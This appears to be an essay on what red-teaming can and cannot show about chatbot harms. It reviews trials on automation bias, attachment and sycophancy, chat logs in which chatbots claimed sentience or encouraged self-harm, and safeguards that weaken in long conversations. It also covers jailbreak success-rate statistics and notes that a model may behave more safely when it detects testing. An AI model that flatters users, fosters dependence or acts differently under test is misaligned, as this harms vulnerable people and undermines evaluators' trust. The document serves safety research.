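Many red-teamers know a lot about AI, and this might protect them from trusting a model too much, even outside their own subject. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

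Physicians with access to the flawed ChatGPT answers scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that consulting ChatGPT was optional and that about 70% of participants did so. The effect on those who read the errors may therefore have been larger.

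In the trial, 20 hours of training wasn't enough to prevent the problem. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. Professional red-teamers have much more practice at making models fail, but this trial gives no reason to assume that the practice carries over to ordinary work when they're busy.

People also struggle to tell whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether the change was for the better. A company that surveyed them would have had trouble telling successful use from over-reliance.

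Knowledge can also lead people to rely on a machine too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed patients with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good advice, and others may have prompted the model poorly. Members of the public also failed to use correct suggestions in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, so a low rate of following bad advice doesn't by itself show that people's trust is calibrated.

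### The first wrong answer

A tester's role may guard against overtrust as much as their knowledge does. Testers expect failure, and companies pay them to find it. Users may have read dozens of correct answers before they see a wrong one, and they are usually trying to get something else done when they read it.

Automation researchers study a decision aid's first failure separately from later ones, because people who notice it may check more carefully from then on. An average over many failures would partly measure people who are already suspicious. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) looked at the first failure after an aid had worked correctly many times. They distinguished aids that give wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, from aids that give no advice when they should, which exposes complacency.

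Trusting a machine too much can become a bigger problem as the machine gets better. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) describes how automation that helps more while it works also does more harm when it fails. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if AI models rarely make errors.

A company can't assume that harm will fall in proportion to a chatbot's errors, because users may check its answers less as it improves. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives wrong answers 1 time in 50 and users act on 20% of them, which makes 4 harmful cases per 1,000 answers. The company then reduces the error rate to 1 in 200, but users check less and act on 60% of the wrong answers, which makes 3 harmful cases per 1,000. Harm has fallen by only 25%, although errors have fallen by 75%.

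Checking less may be reasonable for a user. Checking an answer saves time on average when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the time a mistake would waste, is greater than the time checking takes. If checking takes five minutes and a mistake would waste an hour, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 1 in 12. One statistical rule estimates the chance of a failure after n successes in a row as 1/(n + 2). After ten good answers the estimate is 1 in 12, and after fifty it is 1 in 52, so checking no longer seems worthwhile. A tester who has seen two bad replies in five attempts would estimate the chance at 3 in 7 by the same rule, and would keep checking.

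The user's reasoning fails if the fifty good answers were about recipes and the next one is about medicines, where mistakes may be much more common and much more harmful. It also fails if some of the fifty were wrong and the user never found out, because those errors raised the user's trust when they should have lowered it.

Research on visual search suggests another reason why users may miss errors that testers catch. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. Targets are rare in North American breast screening, for example, where only about 0.4% of the people examined have breast cancer. Bad replies are much rarer in ordinary use than in red teaming, so the same person could easily catch an error as a tester and miss it as a user.

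That last step is an inference, since none of these experiments compared red-teamers with ordinary users. Researchers could test it by giving specialists and beginners the same chatbot replies, with a few planted errors. Half of each group would look for faults, and the other half would complete a task that requires the replies. The results would separate the effect of the role from the effect of knowledge.

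The medical trials probably fall between the two roles. Chanda and colleagues made physicians judge every source before giving a final answer, which is more checking than many would do at work. But the physicians weren't treating real patients, which may have made them less careful.

### What a tester can report

Expert testers can establish that an answer is wrong if they check it against something more reliable than their first impression. They can also report that it is persuasive and explain why. For example, it may cite a source that appears to support it, or use real warning signs to support a false diagnosis, as in the explanation of the mole. A company can act on such a report without knowing how many people would believe the answer.

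Testers can't say how many people will act on an error they find. Their own reactions are a poor guide because they are looking for errors. Experts who use the product for ordinary work would be a better guide, but there is no fixed way to convert their results into a figure for the public. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy about 1.6 times as much among inexperienced radiologists as among very experienced ones. In the aneurysm study, the number of unremarkable ratings from very experienced readers didn't change at all, so multiplying that change by any number would not predict the large effect on beginners. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, so the figure for the public probably also varies with the subject.

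To estimate the number, a company would have to watch people who resemble its users. For the two dangerous medicines, researchers could give volunteers a fictional patient to look after and let them use the chatbot for a week or two. The chatbot would answer every question correctly except one about combining the medicines. The researchers would count how many volunteers gave the patient both, and explain the deception afterwards.

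## Attachment and flattery over weeks of use

A trial of a week or two could show how many volunteers act on a wrong answer about medicines, but it could miss harms that take months to develop or that mainly affect people who are already lonely or unwell. For example, someone may come to depend on a chatbot for company, or lose touch with reality while it agrees with them. Each reply can look harmless, so a tester who reads replies one at a time may find nothing to report.

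### How attachment or a false belief could build up

Attachment might begin when a chatbot writes as a person would, telling the user that it understands or cares. The user starts to anthropomorphise it, attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to it. Because the user feels understood, they come back and confide more. A chatbot with a memory can then bring up what they said last week, which makes it seem to know them. Eventually the user may talk to the chatbot instead of other people, or find other people disappointing by comparison. If that makes them lonelier, they have another reason to return.

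A false belief could grow in a similar way. Suppose someone suspects that their colleagues are plotting against them, and the chatbot calls the suspicion reasonable. The person becomes more certain, trusts the chatbot more and returns with new evidence. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its earlier agreement makes further agreement more likely. The person may also stop talking to anyone who would disagree.

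Researchers have tested several of these links in experiments, mostly one or two at a time. It would be unethical to test the whole sequence by flattering randomly chosen people until some became deluded.

### Human-like replies

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots, including GPT-4o. It tested for 14 human-like behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming to have a body. All four did a lot of relationship-building, and human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

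For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. This gives testers good reason to continue past one reply, but it doesn't show that the behaviour builds up. If a behaviour had the same small chance of appearing in each of five turns, about four-fifths of its first appearances would come after the opening reply. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a human-like reply was more likely in the turn after another one. Either one such reply helps cause the next, or some conversations are more likely to produce them throughout.

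In an experiment to check that people notice human-like behaviours in a chatbot, 1,101 participants chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Participants rated the version with many of these behaviours 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the version with few 3.25. A short session is therefore enough to change how human a chatbot seems, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone became attached to it.

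### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI looked for effects on users' lives. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

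Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. The largest effect was 0.11 on the five-point dependence scale. However, the assigned version affected how long people talked, with text users averaging 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.16. Adjusting for time can therefore distort the result, even though people were randomly assigned. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it longer.

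People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. A tester might easily have expected intimate conversations to create the most dependence.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use. Someone who went through a break-up during the month might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness. To find out whether heavy use caused these outcomes, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

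The trial's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports weak correlations between chatbot use and socialising. People who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

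The trial had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and people who found the chatbot unpleasant or upsetting may have been more likely to leave.

### Users who choose for themselves

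Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as pet names or requests for emotional support. They built the classifiers partly from data collected during red teaming of GPT-4o, so the testers' work helped them decide what to look for.

Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed each sign rarely or never. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. When Phang and colleagues followed heavy users over time, most changed little, but one small group came to show more of the signs and another fewer, changes that an average over all users would hide.

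In the study of ordinary use, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. The trial, in which participants could not choose between voice and text, found no clear evidence that voice produced more of them. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A company that looked only at its live data could have blamed the voice feature for a difference that came mainly from who used it.

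They also warn that harms from repeated use "may not be discernible from interactions with the model alone". The trial may have been too small to include many of the people most at risk. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would include one or two of them.

### Wanting more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Britain that randomised a chatbot's warmth and measured attachment every week. In the trial, 2,028 adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship.

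In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month. This sadness grew by nearly 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. A single-session test would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting appeal and underestimated how attached people became.

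Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect that coming loss more than a steady increase. Kirk and colleagues found that the four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

Moderately warm versions of the chatbot produced more attachment than the warmest one. A red-teamer looking for the most extreme behaviour could therefore miss the style that creates the most attachment in ordinary users. The researchers also randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations, but this didn't affect how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. Several years of memory might have more effect than four weeks.

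Other research on companion chatbots is mixed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, and work suggesting that continued use can deepen disconnection from others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less interaction with people, but this doesn't establish the cause. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, so people may return to a chatbot every day for the same reasons they return to a puzzle.

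### What flattery does to users

Sycophancy can affect people after a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

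The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed what the participant had done, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, participants who used the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than those who used the other. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

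In two further experiments, participants imagined having a conflict and read replies about it. The effect of flattery on their judgements didn't differ significantly between warm and machine-like replies, or between replies they believed came from a person and those they believed came from an AI. Flattery can therefore work without a human-like style, and making a chatbot sound more like a machine might reduce attachment without making users any less convinced that they were right.

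Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference could come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one and followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

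Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, but more certain than those who used the challenging one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral one did. These results suggest that disapproval accounts for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured, although the two teams asked different questions. The evidence that people like flattery is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes ordinary users surer of a belief than a neutral reply would.

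The effects on relationships were clearer, but small:

| Measure after repeated use | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
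| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |

The narrower gap in advice-seeking appeared early and lasted for the full three weeks, so a trial of a few sessions would probably have detected it. But participants felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. This conflicts with the British trial, in which feelings of being understood declined for every version. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so it is unclear whether this part of attachment normally strengthens or fades.

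The effects on relationships were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high prior trust in AI. They could therefore matter across a very large number of users, even though a 0.19-point difference in satisfaction is unlikely to seriously harm one person. Asking users which style they prefer wouldn't reveal the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

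### Reports of delusion and suicide

None of these trials produced a delusion or a death, so the evidence on such cases comes from other kinds of study. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

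In the logs, when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, it often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. Testers can look for dangerous replies like these before release.

We can't tell from the logs how often chatbots cause delusions, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion. They also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it is hard to know whether 80% is unusually high. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may be more likely to elicit them. Long conversations could also be a symptom of mania rather than a cause, since someone who is becoming manic might stay up all night writing to a chatbot.

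The same caution applies to suicides. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide. A log may show that a chatbot gave a harmful reply shortly before someone died, but not what that person would have done without that reply. A company shouldn't wait for proof that such a reply caused a death before fixing it, but the number of these cases doesn't measure how many deaths chatbots cause.

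### When safeguards weaken

A tester may correctly find that a chatbot responds well when someone discloses suicidal thoughts, but a user may still get a dangerous reply much later in a conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

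Two months later, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that its latest models had stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult conversations, so ordinary long ones should go wrong less often. However, a user who returns to the same subject every night has many chances to get a bad reply.

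OpenAI also introduced tests of emotional reliance, which it describes as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), these tests and a new set on delusions, psychosis and mania were created after the August version of the model launched. OpenAI then ran both sets on that version and compared the results with those of the October update. It also estimated how much the rate of undesired replies had fallen in real use.

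| Subject | Failures in the hard test, August | Failures in the hard test, October | Fall in the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% | about 80% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% | 65% |

Like the deception tests on GPT-5, these tests showed the correct direction of the change but overstated its size. The August version failed about half of the emotional-reliance cases, and OpenAI had launched it without a test for this.

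### Testing these harms on purpose

This history suggests that experts can find such harms without waiting for long use, if their company tells them to look. They can write long conversations, ask clinicians to judge the replies and repeat the test on every new model. OpenAI did much of this in 2025, with help from more than 170 clinicians. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test for chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, calls for data that reflect vulnerable people in long conversations, because general collections of chats don't cover their situations well.

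Testing of this kind can show whether a chatbot starts claiming to be conscious after a hundred messages, or stops recommending help to someone in danger, without putting a real person at risk. Experts still have to decide what a good reply is, and in OpenAI's reviews the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

These tests leave out what happens to the user between conversations. In a scripted test, the author decides in advance whether the user gets lonelier or stops seeing friends, and if the script is fixed, the user can't react to what the new model says. A language model playing the user can react, but it has no sleep or friendships for the conversations to affect, and Huang found that simulated users objected far more often than real users when a model wrongly agreed with them. Clinicians can judge from the text whether a reply looks likely to encourage dependence,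 but not whether it did.

Researchers could cover part of this gap by combining tests of replies with trials on people. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on how strongly their replies encouraged a relationship with the user, and placed the typical 2025 model on the warmth scale from their trial. Testers could score a new model the same way and use the trial's results to estimate how much attachment it would produce, without running a new four-week trial for every release.

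Such an estimate would apply to people like the British adults in the trial, who talked to the chatbot for a few minutes each weekday. It could be badly wrong for someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night or is already losing touch with reality. Researchers can't ethically assign people to use chatbots that heavily, but they could invite existing heavy users to regular interviews and, with their consent, compare the interviews with their chats. They could also randomly offer some of these users help to cut down. If loneliness then fell more in that group, that would be much better evidence that heavy use causes loneliness than the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

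## How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

A test can miss something rare simply because it is too small. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, a random sample as large as the MIT and OpenAI trial would have a 23% chance of including no such users.

### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose a failure happens in a share p of cases, and each test is an independent, randomly chosen case. One test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

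**chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a chatbot gives a bad reply in 1 conversation in 1,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has only a 63% chance of including at least one bad reply. Raising the chance to 95% takes 2,995 conversations.

Testers more often face the reverse problem, where they have seen no failures in n tests and want to know how high the failure rate p could still be. The usual upper limit is the rate at which n clean tests would have only a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

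Medicine has used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who had done 100 operations without a complication could still have a true complication rate of 3%.

Under the rule, a company would need three billion test conversations with no failures to be 95% confident that a billion future conversations will produce fewer than one failure on average. Random sampling therefore can't rule out a very rare failure in a widely used product, because the company would have to run more tests than the public has conversations.

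A clean result is also weaker evidence if the testers could have missed failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the people grading a chatbot's replies catch only half of the bad ones, the plausible upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 6/n.

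### Finding users in danger

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, figures also given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. A small random sample would still probably miss both groups.

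| | Possible psychosis or mania | Explicit signs of suicidal planning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Chance that 100 random users include at least one | 6.8% | 13.9% |
| Chance that 400 random users include at least one | 24.4% | 45.1% |
| Random users needed for a 95% chance | 4,279 | 1,996 |

OpenAI used roughly 400 outside testers for GPT-5. If it had picked them at random from its users, each of these two groups, considered separately, would more likely than not have had no members among the testers.

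These percentages measure how many users are in each situation, not how often the model fails or causes harm. Someone with signs of mania may get an excellent reply, and may have been ill before they first used ChatGPT. A company observes a failure only when a user is in the situation and the model also replies badly. Suppose the model responds badly to 2% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania (an invented figure). The company would then have to observe about 214,000 random users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply, even though about 11,000 people would get one every week.

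The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector raises many false alarms. If a detector caught 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, then in a million users it would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 1,000.

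The number of tests needed also depends on whether a company samples people or messages. OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, because even people in a crisis send many messages about other things. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of finding one that does.

### Why experts need far fewer tests

A psychiatrist can write the messages that someone with mania might send, so every test conversation covers that situation. With the same invented 2% rate of bad replies, 149 such conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 214,000 random users. If the psychiatrist learns to push the model in ways that make it fail in 40% of attempts, six conversations are enough.

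This is how a few hundred testers can find problems that a large random sample would miss. They raise the elicitation rate, but their results no longer show how common the failure is in ordinary use. To convert the psychiatrist's 40% into a rate for the public, a company would need to know how much more often those messages appear in the test than in real use.

Researchers can make this correction when the rare event is an unusual reply to a fixed prompt. A language model generates its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when its replies used only the most likely word at each step. Across 10,000 sampled replies to each request,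 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

Sampling that many replies takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produced harmful replies much more often. They then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. A harmful reply that the unsafe version was 1,000 times more likely to give counted as a thousandth of a failure. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, this technique, called importance sampling, matched the estimates from brute-force sampling.

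Red-teamers also make failures more common, but they have no such weights, because nobody knows how likely a real user is to type the same prompts. Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to get round the safeguards. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to the original wording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original would probably have seen no harmful reply, even in 10,000 tries.

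### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a model fails either at an unacceptable rate p₁ or at a lower, acceptable rate p₀. After n independent tests with no failures, the odds that the model is the unacceptable one should be multiplied by:

**[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ**

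To bring this multiplier down to a target t, such as 0.1 for a tenfold fall in the odds, the tester needs:

**n ≥ ln t / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]**

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. A model with the unacceptable rate has a 59% chance of passing all 520 requests, and a model with the acceptable rate has a 77% chance. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should respond to a clean result by lowering the probability of the unacceptable rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result should lower it from 50% to about 7%. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider such test sets nearly worthless, because the sets can provide good evidence about common failures.

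The number of tests needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure:

| Fall in the odds that the model is the worse one | Unacceptable rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

In every column, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. Even if the acceptable rate were zero, the numbers would drop by only about half, so this choice isn't what makes them so large.

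For the rarest failures, a better procedure helps more than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. A campaign that breaks 90% of both leaves the odds unchanged whether it succeeds or fails. This could happen if the testers count any answer to a bomb-making request as a success, including fictional instructions that a safe model might also give.

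Interpreting a red team's result therefore requires knowing how often it succeeds against safe models as well as unsafe ones. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the red team can't get the dangerous answer even from that model, its failure against the new one doesn't show that the new one is safe. Kaur writes that companies often have such models but almost none report the result. The control can still mislead if the new model detects that it is being tested and behaves more safely than usual.

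Counting every attempt as a separate test can also overstate how much testing was done. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one campaign rather than a hundred independent tests. Prompts written from the same template overlap too. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of only 0.1 between results in the same group, they would carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts. So nobody can use the rule of three to turn the 5,000 hours that outsiders spent testing GPT-5 into a failure rate for the public.

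Kaur had to assume the failure rates because companies publish few of them. The success rates of the two campaigns are also illustrative. The sample sizes follow from the formula, but we often don't know where a particular danger falls in the table.

### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teaming reports often include an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is usually the share of goals that attackers achieve, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, rather than the share of attacks that work. A study can therefore raise the rate just by allowing more attempts at each goal.

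Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaking methods. Its researchers generated 392 replies to each request with the first method and used the most promising one, but generated only one reply with the second. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply each time, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time, so the comparison didn't show which method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried plain harmful requests on a Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak but 50 tries each and a setting that made replies more random. They succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though that study used a different judge to decide which attempts succeeded.

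An accurate failure rate for single attempts isn't enough to predict how often repeated attempts will succeed. Suppose two models each give harmful replies in 1% of attempts. One has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, while the other always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, an attacker would succeed at least once on about 63% of requests with the first model and 1% with the second.

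*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) argues that success over many attempts is the more faithful measure of risk. That makes sense for a determined attacker, but the failure rate on a single attempt is more relevant to someone who asks once about chest pain and acts on the answer.

Errors by the judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack worked, can also create apparent differences between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. But the judge misses more real failures from one system and raises more false alarms about the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The test requests can also be poorly chosen. One collection of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using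 adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any sensible rule.

Red teaming can still show that a failure is possible. But a lower attack success rate in the next model is evidence of better safety only if the goals, the number of attempts and the accuracy of the judging stayed the same.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test with no failures can still be informative, because some prompts may have come closer to causing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures in a much larger release. They estimate the probability, however small, that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour in response to each test prompt. They then look at how quickly this probability rises among the most dangerous prompts and assume that the pattern continues.

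Suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. If the exponent keeps halving each time prompts become ten times as rare, the chance will be at least 10⁻² for the worst 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst 1 in 100,000. A company that had tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no harmful replies, but it could use this trend to predict that a release with 100,000 such prompts would include one that produces a harmful reply about one time in ten.

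Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to this pattern on a transformed scale, using the ten highest-scoring prompts. To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

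Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers adapt or users find new uses for a model, and their largest test sets had far fewer prompts than a real release would. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe two ways the forecast can go wrong. The line may bend beyond the range of the test, or the test may contain no examples of a rare and especially dangerous kind of prompt. They used the method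 on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

The difference from the earlier results may come from the prompts. Jones and colleagues used the same model to write all their requests about a substance, so a small sample was likely to resemble the rest, whereas real users' prompts vary more. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict how a model will respond to a rare kind of prompt if its responses to common ones carry little information about it. They propose retraining the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. This greatly improved the forecasts in their experiments, but they tested it on models far smaller than the leading ones.

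### What a company can claim after a clean test

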